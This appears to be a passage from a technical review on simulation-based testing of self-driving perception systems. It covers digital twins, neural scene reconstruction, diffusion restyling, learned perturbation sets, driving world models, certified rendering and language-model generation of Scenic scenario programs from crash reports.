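Much of the effort goes into surveying and modelling. Lim and colleagues used existing models of the two districts and had to discard every recording that left the mapped area for even one frame. They were also limited by their stock of 3D vehicles. When they chose replacements by appearance as well as size, the average corner error rose from 0.58 to 0.63 metres, because the vehicle that looked most like the real one wasn't always the closest in size. Later steps in aligning the sensors reduced the error.

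Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, list the faults of two lidar twins of road junctions, one in Hannover and one in Los Angeles. They were competing in a challenge that allowed only synthetic training data but tested the detectors on real scans. Some of the faults concern the scenes and some concern the rendering:

| | Twin | Real site | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
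| Walking pedestrians | None | Present | Mix of scenes |
| Car outline in the scan (Hannover) | 3.4 × 1.4 m | 4.0 × 1.8 m | 3D models and sensor |
| Points on a car within 10 m (Hannover) | 213 | 406 | Sensor model |
| Box around a bicycle | Tighter | Includes the rider | Labelling convention |

Correcting these faults helped more than any change to the detectors. When Chen and Kuo rebuilt the Hannover training data with objects of realistic size and density, three detectors' average precision for cars rose from 0.56–0.57 to 0.62–0.64 on real validation scans. The corrections required measurements from real scans and labels, so the data were not purely synthetic. On the final test, such corrections typically kept between a quarter and three quarters of their validation gain.

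The challenge also scored how realistic each team's synthetic scans were. Chen and Kuo raised their Hannover score from 0.589 to 0.947 by matching the number of points in each small cell of space. For comparison, two sets of real scans scored 0.949 against each other. Only about 29% of the points came from the twin, and software placed the rest at random within the cells. A near-perfect realism score therefore did not guarantee that cars in the scan kept their shape.

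### Scenes rebuilt from recordings

Engineers can reconstruct a street from recorded images instead of modelling it by hand. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a neural network that stores the colour and density of each point in a scene. Gaussian splatting represents the scene with many soft, coloured blobs. Both methods adjust the model until its renderings match the recording, and the result includes the street's real materials and light.

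In 2024, a good reconstruction could still mislead a detector. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 111 scenes from the nuScenes recordings and held back some of the frames. They ran three detectors on those frames and on renderings from the same viewpoints.

| Detector | Real images | NeRF images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% |
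| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% |

The images were identical for all three detectors, so the size of the gap depends on the detector as well as the renderer. A gap measured for one detector may not apply to another.

Lindström and colleagues proposed making the detectors less sensitive to flaws in the renderings. Fine-tuning on NeRF-like images reduced the losses to between 14% and 32%. However, fine-tuning changes the system under test and can make it worse on real images, where PETR's score fell from 38.6 to 31.4.

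The images also get worse when the camera leaves the recorded path. For a fine-tuned BEVFormer, a score for the agreement between detections on real and rendered images fell from 77% to 60% when the camera moved 2 metres sideways. Some of the drop may be because the new viewpoint is harder, which can't be checked without real photographs from there. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) avoids this problem by reconstructing each scene from the front camera alone and then rendering the view of the front-left camera, which recorded a real image to compare against.

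These limits matter for scenario programs, which are useful because they can vary the scene. The program for TaxiNet started the plane up to 8 metres either side of the centreline, four times the largest shift in the NeRF study. Lindström and colleagues also left out night scenes and heavy rain, because no neural rendering method for driving could handle lens flare and water spray at the time.

Gaussian splatting did well in a test on a single street. For *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) drove a research car along 450 metres of a residential road in Munich, with a neural network steering from camera images. They rebuilt the street in the CARLA simulator and ran the same network there, first on CARLA's own images and then on images rendered with Gaussian splatting.

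| | Runs completed | Average share of route driven |
|---|---|---|
| Real street | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| CARLA with splatted images | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| CARLA with its own images | 0 of 3 | 21% |

All three failures on CARLA's images were false alarms, and splatting removed them. But the real car never failed, so the test can't show whether a splatted street would reveal a real failure or hide it. The car in the splatted simulation also spent 67% of the time outside the corridor that the researchers had drawn around the real path, by about half a metre on average.

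The labels are less reliable than the rendered images. Jannussi and colleagues compared the object classes in CARLA's rebuilt scene with those in the real images. The overlap was 0.85 for the road but only 0.58 for cars, because the software had to estimate where each parked car stood. The splatted image shows a car where the recording had it, while CARLA checks for collisions with a copy that may be in a slightly different place. A test could therefore record a crash with a car that the network detected correctly and avoided. The tool also handles only parked vehicles so far.

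Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. *Instant NuRec* (2026) reconstructs a driving scene in about 1.5 seconds, compared with about 75 minutes for the earlier NuRec method, and its reconstructions look only slightly worse. Five configurations of driving software ranked in the same order with both methods. That supports replacing the slower method with the faster one, though it doesn't show that the ranking would hold on a real road.

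### Restyled simulator frames

The third remedy keeps the simulator and changes how its frames look. A diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in small steps, repaints each frame. To preserve the layout, it also receives guides such as a depth map or a map of which pixels belong to the road. This needs no recording of the particular scene, so it can in principle cover everything that a scenario program can produce. (Generators that replace the simulator altogether are a separate case.)

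The diffusion model may paint over something that has a label. Researchers call this semantic flipping, and preventing it conflicts with realism. Lim and colleagues used one method that stays close to the rendered frame, which preserved shapes well but left the pictures looking simulated. Another method produced more realistic pictures and kept the general layout, but lost thin structures such as lane markings. A test would then count it as a lane detector's error when the detector missed lines that were no longer in the image.

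Many projects assume that the original labels remain correct after restyling. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026) restyles videos for warehouse robots with Nvidia's Cosmos Transfer 2.5. It guides the model with object classes, edges and a blurred copy of each frame, and carries the original labels over to the new video. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) uses a threshold to reject images whose content has changed too much, but still assumes that the correct driving action stays the same. It excludes snow and rain because a driver should steer and brake differently on a slippery road.

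Restyled images are much better for training than for testing. Lim and colleagues trained FCOS3D on rendered images alone and tested it on real ones. It scored only 18% as high as it did after training on real images. After training on restyled images, it scored 90% as high. But a detector trained on real images scored only 61% as high on restyled images as on real ones. A training set can probably tolerate many images with a missing or distorted car, as long as most are right. In a test, each such image can produce a false alarm or hide a failure.

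For generated lidar scans, *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) reports an "object support recall" of 0.885 for one Cosmos model and 0.816 for another. If this is the share of labelled objects that still have lidar points on them, as the name suggests, about 12% of the labels for the first model and 18% for the second referred to objects that a detector could not have found.

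### Lidar noise and radar echoes

Simulated lidar can be too clean. One of CARLA's lidar models adds no noise, so *Mind the Domain Gap* (2025) added random errors to the measured distances. Added errors need to resemble the real sensor's, however. *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception* (2021) fed real radar data and the output of three radar models into the same tracking algorithm. In its example scenario, the simplest model gave small tracking errors, similar to the real radar's. The two models that also simulated sensor errors gave noisier results, so the extra detail made the simulation less faithful for that tracker.

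Radar also responds to things that a camera can't see. *RadarTwin* (2026) compared simulated and real radar signals from household objects. The simulation put the objects at the right distance and ranked the materials correctly by brightness. In the real signals, room fixtures that the researchers hadn't modelled added clutter, and the liquid in a filled bottle strengthened its echo. A scenario program for radar therefore needs a feature for a bottle's contents, which a program for a camera can leave out if the bottle is opaque.

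## Scenario programs compared with learned image generators

Restyling changes how a simulator's frames look, but the simulator still supplies their content. An engineer can instead train a neural network on example images to generate similar ones, without using a simulator or programming what fog looks like. The specification is then the set of images that the network can produce.

### Images decoded from a bounded code

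In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) proposed replacing the pixel ball with a learned image generator. They wanted classifiers to cope with fog, blur and changes in lighting, which are hard to express as formulas over pixels. They note that Robey and colleagues were working on a similar method at the same time, with a different type of generator.

Wong and Kolter's method needs pairs of images, such as a clear picture and the same picture in fog. It uses them to train a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three neural networks:

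- The encoder takes both images of a pair and describes the change between them as a code z, a list of a few hundred numbers.
- The prior network takes only the original image and predicts which codes are likely for it.
- The decoder g takes the original image x and a code, and produces a changed image g(z, x).

Training rewards the networks for reproducing the second image of each pair and penalises codes that are unlikely under the prior. The penalty keeps the codes for real changes close together, so a ball of moderate size can hold them. If we rescale the codes so that the most likely one is zero, the specification for an image x is

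S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε },

where ‖z‖ is the length of the code (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If codes had only two entries and ε were 5, the code (3, 4) would be just inside the ball and (4, 4) outside it. Whether (3, 4) produces fog or blur depends on the trained network. To choose ε, Wong and Kolter encode a separate set of pairs and take the length of the longest code.

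They ask for two properties. The "necessary subset" property holds for a real pair if the set contains an image very close to the real changed one. "Sufficient likelihood" holds if randomly drawn codes are likely enough to produce something like that image. Necessary subset concerns what the set can contain, like the support of a scenario program, and matters when searching for failures. Sufficient likelihood concerns the distribution and matters when drawing training images.

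Wong and Kolter prove that a well-trained autoencoder has both properties. If the decoder accurately reproduces a real changed image from codes that are likely under the prior, some code within a known radius gives a close match. The average error over random codes is also bounded, but the bound is much larger.

Neither property limits what else the set can contain. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error function that is zero for nearly every code but has a spike of height a and width 2/a². For a = 100, the average error is below 0.01 and the worst is 100. Training reduces the average error but not necessarily the worst, so a well-trained set can still contain images that no camera would record, which was also an objection to the pixel ball.

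An average error can also hide an omission. Suppose one pair in 2,000 shows lens flare, and the closest image in the set has an error of 0.1 for those pairs and 0.005 for the rest. The average is about 0.00505, so a table rounded to three decimal places would show 0.005 whether or not the set could reproduce lens flare.

### Twelve corruptions and 25 kinds of light

Wong and Kolter built sets for several kinds of change, including the three below. The errors are mean squared differences from the real changed image and can be compared only within a row.

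| Kind of change | ε | Closest image in the set | Random image | Furthest image found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits turned, resized and moved | 14 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Small photographs with 12 types of corruption | 28 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| Photographs under different lighting | 17 | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

The corruptions included fog, snow, several kinds of blur and JPEG compression, all at the highest severity. Wong and Kolter applied them to the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They then trained classifiers in different ways and attacked each one by searching the ball for a code that changed the classifier's prediction.

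| Training images | Clean | Same 12 corruptions | 3 new corruptions | Worst code, ε = 3.9 | Worst code, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Corrupted photographs | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random images from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Worst images from the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

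(The paper's text gives 17.8% at ε = 3.9 for the classifier trained on corrupted photographs, but in its table that figure belongs to ε = 10.2.)

The last two columns favor the learned set, because the attacks come from the same generator as the training images in the bottom two rows. The column of new corruptions is a fairer test. Accuracy there was almost 5 points higher after training on the learned set than after training on the corrupted photographs themselves, so the generator apparently added useful variety. Training on random images worked nearly as well as training on worst-case ones.

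The radii are hard to interpret because the number alone doesn't show which corruptions are covered. Half of the real corruptions have codes shorter than 3.9 and three quarters have codes shorter than 10.2, so even the widest published attack leaves out a quarter of them. Wong and Kolter also found that different corruptions lie at different distances from the centre: a ball of radius 5 contains all of the defocus blur but no fog, frost or snow. "Robust at ε = 3.9" is therefore some evidence about how a model handles blur and compression, but almost none about how it handles weather.

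They also certified some classifiers with randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the code many times (here 10,000) and takes the classifier's most common answer. If the majority is large enough, no code within a calculated distance can change that answer, with a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. The best smoothed classifier was certifiably correct on 39.4% of the test images at ε = 3.9, and on none at 10.2.

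For lighting, the researchers used about a thousand scenes, each photographed by others under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label each pixel by material, such as fabric or plastic. A network trained on the photographs labeled 45.2% of pixels correctly under ordinary changes of lighting but 27.1% under the worst code in the full ball. A network trained on worst cases from the learned set scored 41.7% and 35.4%, respectively. At the full radius, some of the worst images had shadows dark enough to obscure the objects. Failure on such images may not be the network's fault, but the specification has no rule to exclude them.

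### A world model that takes orders

The entries of Wong and Kolter's code have no names, but developers of self-driving cars have since built much larger generators that accept named conditions. Developers call these generators world models because they predict how the view from a car changes over time. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes Wayve's model, which accepts the car's own motion, the arrangement of other road users, the type of road and environmental factors. Waymo (2026) controls its model with text prompts, driving inputs and scene layouts, and the model produces lidar data as well as camera images. *HelloWorld* (2026) argues that a practical driving world model must let engineers alter the simulated world on purpose, as well as produce realistic pictures.

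Nvidia describes its own model in detail in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026). OmniDreams has about 2 billion parameters and learned from roughly 21,500 hours of driving in 15 countries. It accepts four inputs:

- an image to start from
- a text prompt for the weather, lighting and time of day
- a drawing of the lanes, signs and boxes around road users, as seen from the camera
- its own most recent frames

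During a test, the driving software chooses an action, and a simulator called AlpaSim calculates where everything will be a moment later. OmniDreams then generates the next few camera frames, and the cycle repeats.

Nvidia's researchers measured realism with the Fréchet video distance, a counterpart of FID for video, in which lower is better. On 1,000 clips not used in training, the final model scored 24.8 with the slower of two decoders and 45.4 with the faster one, which Nvidia uses for real-time simulation. Realism also declines as the model generates new frames from its own earlier ones. In a separate test with 20-second videos, the distance rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five.

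To measure how closely OmniDreams follows the drawing, the researchers ran existing detectors on its videos and compared the detections with the boxes and lanes they had asked for. The vehicle detector had an average precision of 0.400, with some tolerance for errors in distance, and the lane detector had an F1 score of 0.828. The table doesn't include the same detectors' scores on the real videos, so readers can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from OmniDreams. A vehicle score of 0.42 on real video would mean that OmniDreams follows the drawing almost perfectly, while 0.70 would mean that many vehicles are missing, distorted or misplaced. For the text prompt, the researchers provide example pictures but no score.

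This way of checking is also ambiguous when the aim is to test perception. If a detector finds no car where the engineer asked for one, either the detector missed it or the generator never drew it. Another detector can't reliably tell which happened, because it might miss the same unusual cars. People would have to look at the pictures for at least a sample of the failures.

Nvidia also compared OmniDreams with NuRec, its system for reconstructing recorded streets. Four driving policies ranked in the same order in both systems, by total collisions and departures from the road over 501 scenes. This is fairly weak evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world, though *NVIDIA OmniDreams* treats it as direct evidence. Three of the four policies were the same network with four, two and one cameras, so their order was easy to predict, and Nvidia had built the fourth from OmniDreams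 itself. The comparison also counted only incidents within 4 metres of the recorded path, where NuRec works well and a generator is least needed.

### The five questions again

The table applies the five audit questions to a scenario program with its simulator, a learned set like Wong and Kolter's, and a world model like OmniDreams.

| Can a reviewer ... | Scenario program | Bounded code | World model |
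|---|---|---|---|
| read what it includes? | Mostly. Ranges and rules are text, but the simulator determines their appearance. | No. A radius of 28 does not name any kind of change. | Partly. Prompts and boxes are readable, but the network fills in everything else. |
| test a particular scene? | Usually, if the scene has labels. | Partly, for an image. A search may find a close match, but its failure proves nothing. | Partly. An engineer can ask for the scene but then has to check the picture. |
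| see what is missing? | Only by thinking of a feature and looking for it. | Only by trying examples. | Only by trying examples or searching the training data. |
| find out how likely each scene is? | Yes, by calculating or sampling, unless a search algorithm sets the values. | Partly. Codes have known probabilities, but someone has to count the fog in sampled images. | No, unless the user adds a distribution over the inputs. |
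| compare two versions? | Yes for the text. A new simulator version can change the images without changing the program. | Only if the network is the same. The larger radius then includes the smaller. | Yes for prompts and layouts, but not for a retrained network. |

Programs do better on four of the questions. No method does well on the third, but a program has a short list of features that a reviewer can compare with a list of things seen on real roads.

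The tests in the second row also take different inputs. The membership algorithm for Scenic programs needs a labelled scene, so it can't determine whether the simulator would ever produce a particular photograph. The search through codes works directly on images, so a reviewer with a photograph of an odd reflection that once confused a detector can roughly test whether the learned set contains it.

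These answers are inferred from how the specifications work. None of this research provides direct evidence that people audit programs better than generators. A simple experiment could test this. Researchers would remove motorcycles from a scenario program and from a generator's training data, give the program and the generator to separate groups of reviewers for an hour, and count how many in each group notice. A second round could remove something visual, such as glare from a wet road. The program's reviewers would probably do better in the first round, but in the second, reviewers who look at sampled pictures might do better than those who read code.

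### What a short program leaves to the simulator

An auditor who approves a scenario program approves only part of the specification, because the simulator also determines what appears in the images. The program may be eight lines long, but the simulator is a large piece of software that no reviewer will read. Simulators introduced the shadow and the runway crossing that caused errors in TaxiNet, as well as the stray pedestrians in scenes from Grand Theft Auto V.

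Engineers can run experiments on a simulator without reading its code, as Fremont and colleagues did when they switched off shadows in X-Plane. A learned image generator has no such switch unless training happened to create one. An engineer could add "no shadows" to a text prompt, but the network might also change the clouds or the colour of the tarmac. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports that features an edit does not target stay visually stable, and its evidence is a set of example pictures.

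Every scene sampled from a scenario program meets the program's requirements, and the simulator's labels are exact for its own images. A learned image generator may not place an object at the requested position. This difference may matter more for testing perception than the readability of the code, because failures can't be counted without reliable right answers.

### What a generator learned, and what its makers removed

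The main argument for generators is that real images contain variation that nobody thought to write down. Wong and Kolter's result on new corruptions supports this a little, though these were a blur, a spatter effect and a change of colour saturation, all fairly similar to the ones in training. OmniDreams can also generate moving windscreen wipers and walking pedestrians, which are difficult for systems that reconstruct a street from recordings.

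However, what a generator learns depends on which data its developers keep. Before training OmniDreams, Nvidia's researchers discarded recordings with visible camera flaws, such as colour fringing, and recordings in which the automatic labels for objects were highly uncertain. They also thinned out repetitive stretches, such as straight motorways, and later gave extra weight to rare weather and roadworks. These steps are sensible for training a stable generator, but a car's detector may well miss the same objects that an automatic labeller finds hard to identify, so discarding those recordings may have removed some of the most useful test scenes. An auditor could not tell this from the finished network and would need the filtering rules, and preferably access to the data. An auditor could answer some questions about omissions with Nvidia's tool for searching its recordings by caption, appearance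 and motion.

Another argument is that a generator is a neural network, so a verifier can analyse it together with the perception network. If g turns a code into an image and f turns the image into an estimate, then f(g(z, x)) is a single network whose input is the code, and existing tools accept input sets like the ball ‖z‖ ≤ ε. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett have used a learned image model in this way to verify controllers for the taxiing problem.

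For an ordinary simulator, nobody has a comparable network to give to the verifier. However, the proof covers only the images that the generator produces, and its conditions are stated in terms of a code that has no plain meaning. A regulator could understand "correct for every camera position within half a metre" but not "correct for every code shorter than 3.9". The generator's size is also an obstacle. Wong and Kolter's certificates were for small images, and even then none of the photographs could be certified at the larger radius. A model with 2 billion parameters that draws on its own earlier frames is much harder to verify.

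### Scenes from a program, images from a network

The two approaches can be combined, with a program choosing the scene and a network producing the images. OmniDreams and AlpaSim already work roughly like this, although their scenes come from recordings and traffic models, not a Scenic program. In principle, a Scenic program could supply the positions of the cars for the drawing, and its weather and time of day could become the text prompt. A reviewer would still be able to read the layout, rules and probabilities in the program.

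The starting image is an awkward extra input. It largely determines how the street looks, so it is part of the specification, and it has to agree with the program's scene. When Nvidia's researchers added unusual objects to the starting image without adding matching boxes to the drawing, the videos often contained visual flaws and inconsistent motion.

They solved this by training a version of the model with some of the boxes for moving objects randomly removed, so that it learned to keep an object in view and move it plausibly without a box. That helps with testing how a car reacts to a strange animal on the road, but the simulator then has no record of where the animal is, so an engineer who wants to test a detector has no label for it.

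As with CARLA's rain, the recorded scene has to include the random noise that a generator starts from, or a counterexample may not be reproducible.

### A runway made of two lines

A different compromise is to use a renderer so simple that a verifier can analyse it exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, did this for an aircraft that lands by camera. They reduced the runway to its two edge lines and the picture to black and white pixels. The camera is an ideal pinhole, for which the position of a point in the picture follows from

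distance from the image centre = focal length × sideways distance / distance ahead.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a runway edge 20 metres to the side appears 20 pixels from the image centre when it is 1,000 metres ahead, and 40 pixels away at 500 metres.

Verification tools work well with networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such networks can represent only functions made of flat pieces, so they can't do the division in the formula exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the plane's state by where the ends of a runway line appear in the picture, instead of by its altitude and distance. These coordinates already include the division, so a ReLU network with hand-set weights can do the rest of the drawing.

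They join this network to the one that controls the plane. Then they divide the possible states into small regions and use the aircraft's dynamics to work out which control actions are acceptable in each. A standard tool checks that the joined network always produces acceptable actions. This lets them check requirements on the whole landing, such as touching down before the end of a 3,000-metre runway.

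An auditor can understand every part of this specification, but it contains no rain, shadows, tyre marks or other aircraft. A proof for two white lines on black would not have revealed TaxiNet's problem with shadows. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) later used the same kind of geometry to design networks that estimate the plane's position with a certified limit on the error. It tested these networks on data from event-based cameras, which respond to changes in brightness and so mostly pick out edges.

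### Certified bounds for Gaussian-splat scenes

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to much more realistic images, rendered with Gaussian splatting. The renderer moves each coloured blob in the scene into the camera's coordinates, projects it onto the picture, calculates how strongly it covers each pixel, and blends the colours from front to back. Li and colleagues replace the single camera position with a range of positions and carry upper and lower limits through every step. This gives each pixel a range of colours that is guaranteed to include its colour in every picture the renderer could produce from those positions.

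Sorting the blobs by distance is a problem because their order can change as the camera moves. If a red, a green and a blue blob could each be in front, a careless calculation counts all three at full strength and allows the pixel to be white. Li and colleagues therefore compare the blobs in pairs instead of sorting them. In a small example with three blobs, this lowered the upper limit on a pixel's red value from 0.653 to 0.575. The highest red value they found by sampling was 0.574.

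On full scenes the limits are much looser. The gap below is the average distance between the upper and lower limits for a pixel's colour. The largest possible gap is 1.73, which means the pixel could be anything from black to white.

| Scene | Blobs | Camera shift (scene units) | Time | Certified gap | Gap found by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer | 57,000 | 0.1 in any direction | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
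| Garden | 524,000 | 0.05 in one direction | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump | 751,000 | 0.002 in any direction | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Airport | 878,000 | 0.5 in any direction | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |

Sampling can miss extreme views, so the true gaps lie between the last two columns. For the garden, the certified gap is nearly two thirds of the maximum, and the set of allowed pictures includes many nonsensical ones. The pixel ball has the same problem, but worse. Dividing the range of camera positions into smaller parts reduces the gap, but slowly. For a scene of pine trees, going from 100 parts to 200 reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and increased the time from 48 to 82 minutes, for pictures of only 72 by 72 pixels.

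A later paper from the same group, also with the short title *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), extends the method to neural radiance fields and passes the limits on to perception networks, including an image classifier, an object detector and a network that estimates position. In one example, a camera circles an aeroplane, and the method certifies the viewing angles from which the classifier will always recognise it. Ji and colleagues report an excess over sampled results of up to 3%, which is a large improvement on the gaps in the table if they measure it in a comparable way.

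A reviewer can interpret a range of camera positions, unlike a latent code, and a scenario program could specify that range directly. However, the guarantee covers pictures of the reconstructed scene, not photographs of the real place. The method can also handle ranges in the scene itself, such as the positions of blobs, but to handle rain it would need a model of rain that fits into the same calculation.

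## Writing scenario programs from crash reports with language models

Writing a scenario program requires knowing both the scenario language and the situation to be tested. Crash investigators have described thousands of dangerous situations in ordinary prose, and a language model can turn that prose into code in a few minutes. The result is as readable as a human-written program. But a reviewer usually assumes that somebody chose each range of values for a reason, and a range from a language model may be made up.

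### Three ways a generated program can be wrong

*ScenicNL* (Elmaaroufi, Shanker et al., 2024) describes an early attempt to generate Scenic programs from more than 500 reports of crashes involving self-driving cars in California. Fewer than 30 examples of Scenic code were public at the time, and ordinary prompts didn't produce working programs. The researchers therefore had the model reason before writing code, first by simulating a discussion among three crash experts who had to agree on which objects mattered. The model then listed details missing from the report, such as a car's speed, and the simulated experts debated how to fill them in, sometimes with probability distributions. Finally, the model wrote the program in parts and corrected them using error messages from Scenic's compiler. Up to 90% of the programs had correct syntax.

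A program with correct syntax can still be wrong. There are three kinds of error to look for:

- **It doesn't run.** The compiler finds only some of these errors, because Scenic doesn't check types or references until the program runs.
- **It describes the wrong situation.** The program runs, but the cars do something that isn't in the report.
- **Its ranges are invented.** The situation is right, but the speeds, distances or probabilities have no source.

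Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured the first two separately in *Chat2Scenic*, using 123 descriptions from crash data, United Nations vehicle regulations and a driving benchmark. With their best setup, 94 of the 123 programs ran (76%). Human evaluators gave those 94 an average score of 76% for how well they matched their descriptions. Roads scored 91% and weather and time of day 96%, but moving objects, which are usually the point of the test, scored only 58%.

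With the same method, the share of programs that ran varied by model from 0% for some small open models to 76% for Gemini 3 Flash, so newer models may well make fewer errors of the first two kinds. Invented ranges are harder to eliminate, because no model can extract a car's speed from a report that doesn't give it.

### One crash, from report to simulation

Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, don't let the model write Scenic code at all. Their method has five steps:

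1. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, reads a crash summary, a sketch of the scene and the relevant traffic rules. It fills in a structured form covering the environment, the road, the vehicles and the rules that somebody broke.
2. The same model checks the form against the same evidence and corrects it.
3. A conventional program standardises the entries and fills any gaps with fixed defaults.
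4. A template turns the form into a Scenic program for a straight road, a curve, a junction or a T-junction.
5. The CARLA simulator runs the program. Autoware, an open-source driving system, controls the ego, and a monitor checks 11 California traffic rules.

Safa and colleagues call the form an "Extended Scenic DSL" (domain-specific language), but it can describe much less than Scenic. A vehicle is a car or a truck with a behaviour and a relative position. The published grammar has no pedestrians and no field for speed.

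One of their examples is case 128697 from a US government crash database. On a cloudy day, the driver of a Chevrolet fell asleep, drifted across the centre line and hit an oncoming Volkswagen. The table shows how the template's published rules handle the main details.

| Detail | Crash summary | Scenic program |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Daylight | 12:00 |
| Weather | Cloudy | One fixed preset, `CloudyNoon` |
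| Road | Two lanes, two-way | A straight road on CARLA's Town02 map |
| Road surface | Dry | No field in the form |
| Directions | West and east | Opposite |
| Speeds | Not given | 8 to 12 m/s |
| Volkswagen, presumably the ego | New Beetle | Lincoln MKZ |
| Chevrolet | Monte Carlo | Random choice from common models |

The template takes a default speed of 10 metres per second and widens it to a range of 8 to 12. Safa and colleagues describe Town02 as rural, and a common speed limit on rural American roads is 55 miles per hour, or about 25 metres per second. If the real cars were going that fast, the simulation runs the crash at less than half their speed. A car needs about four times the distance to stop from twice the speed, so a safe run in this test would be weak evidence about the real crash. The template writes the speed as a `VerifaiRange`, so the program doesn't define how likely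 each speed is.

Fixed defaults are easier to audit because an auditor has to read them only once. In Elmaaroufi and colleagues' method, the model can generate a new distribution for every crash. Each distribution might suit its crash better than a default would, but the auditor has to check them all.

A default can also change the type of crash. If the form doesn't give the vehicles' relative direction, the converter has them drive towards each other, because that is the most dangerous arrangement. A rear-end crash with this entry missing would become a head-on crash.

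### What the accuracy figures cover

Safa and colleagues compared the model's forms for 50 crashes with forms that people had written. The model scored 100% on the environment and the road, 98% on the broken rules and 97% on the vehicles. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) Most errors came from vague legal wording and unclear arrows in the sketches.

These figures measure the accuracy of the form, not the finished program. If a report doesn't mention the weather, "not mentioned" is scored as correct, but the program still needs some weather, and the figures don't cover values invented to fill such gaps.

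The researchers then generated 2,000 random variants of each scenario and chose 20 for two people to compare with the original reports. Two scenarios received the top rating, "match", in more than 80% of judgments. Even if all 20 variants had been chosen at random and had matched, up to 14% of all the variants could still be wrong. Safa and colleagues argue that studies like theirs should use the kappa statistic to report how well the human judges agreed. They quote a value of 0.68 from an earlier study but give none for their own.

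The paper also reports that the variants consistently triggered the intended traffic violations, such as crossing into the oncoming lane. In the Chevrolet crash, however, the scripted car crosses the line, so that violation shows that the script works, not that Autoware made a mistake. The paper mentions some unexpected failures by Autoware but doesn't count them separately from the scripted violations.

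### Which check catches which error

| Check | Doesn't run | Wrong situation | Invented ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler or schema | Partly | No. "Sunny" is as valid an entry as "cloudy". | No |
| Second reading by the same model | Partly | Partly. It may repeat its own mistake. | Only if it has to flag values without a source |
| Comparison with the sketch | No | Yes, for anything the sketch shows | Rarely. Sketches seldom show speeds. |
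| Monitor on the run | No. There is no run to check. | Yes, if the monitor has the right rule | No. Every value in the range may pass. |

A monitor is less independent than it looks if the same model supplies both its rule and the scenario. In Safa and colleagues' method, GPT-4o mini fills in the scenario and the rules that somebody broke, so a single misreading of the crash report can affect both.

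None of these checks reliably catches an invented range. Catching one requires outside evidence, such as measured speeds on similar roads. An easier first step would be to label each value as coming from the report, a default or the model's guess. The prompt for the *ScenicRules* benchmark, by contrast, forbids comments in the program, where such labels could go.

### OpenSCENARIO DSL

A Scenic author has to supply probabilities, even without evidence for them. ASAM OpenSCENARIO DSL, a language from an industry standards body, makes them optional. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, use an overtaking scenario to explain it. With the cars renamed, it looks like this:

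```
1   scenario overtake:
2     fast: car
3     slow: car
4     do parallel():
5       slow.drive()
6       serial:
7         fast.drive() with:
8           lane(same_as: slow, at: start)
9           lane(left_of: slow, at: end)
10          position([10..20]m, behind: slow, at: start)
11        fast.drive() with:
12          position([1..10]m, ahead_of: slow, at: end)
13        fast.drive() with:
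14          lane(same_as: slow, at: end)
15          position([5..10]m, ahead_of: slow, at: end)
```

The fast car starts 10 to 20 metres behind the slow one, moves to its left, gets ahead and returns to its lane. The code doesn't specify when to steer or how hard to accelerate, so any run that meets the conditions is an instance of the scenario. Formally, a run from time t to time t′ satisfies two `serial` phases if the first phase holds from t to some time t″ in between and the second holds from t″ to t′.

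`[10..20]m` only requires the distance to be between 10 and 20 metres. Scenic's `Range(10, 20)` also makes every distance in that range equally likely before any requirements apply. An OpenSCENARIO author can add probabilities, but a program without them, like one in M-SDL, can't support a claim about how often a system fails.

The standard also has an older XML version, which describes a concrete scenario step by step. The two versions have little in common apart from the name.

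### Solvers instead of samplers

Something still has to turn the conditions into a particular run. Bartocci and colleagues built RoadLogic, which they describe as the first open-source tool for this. It works as follows:

1. It translates the scenario into an automaton, a diagram of phases with conditions for moving between them.
2. A logic solver finds a rough plan on a grid of cells that are one metre long and one lane wide.
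3. A motion planner turns the plan into realistic driving.
4. A monitor built from the same automaton checks the resulting run.

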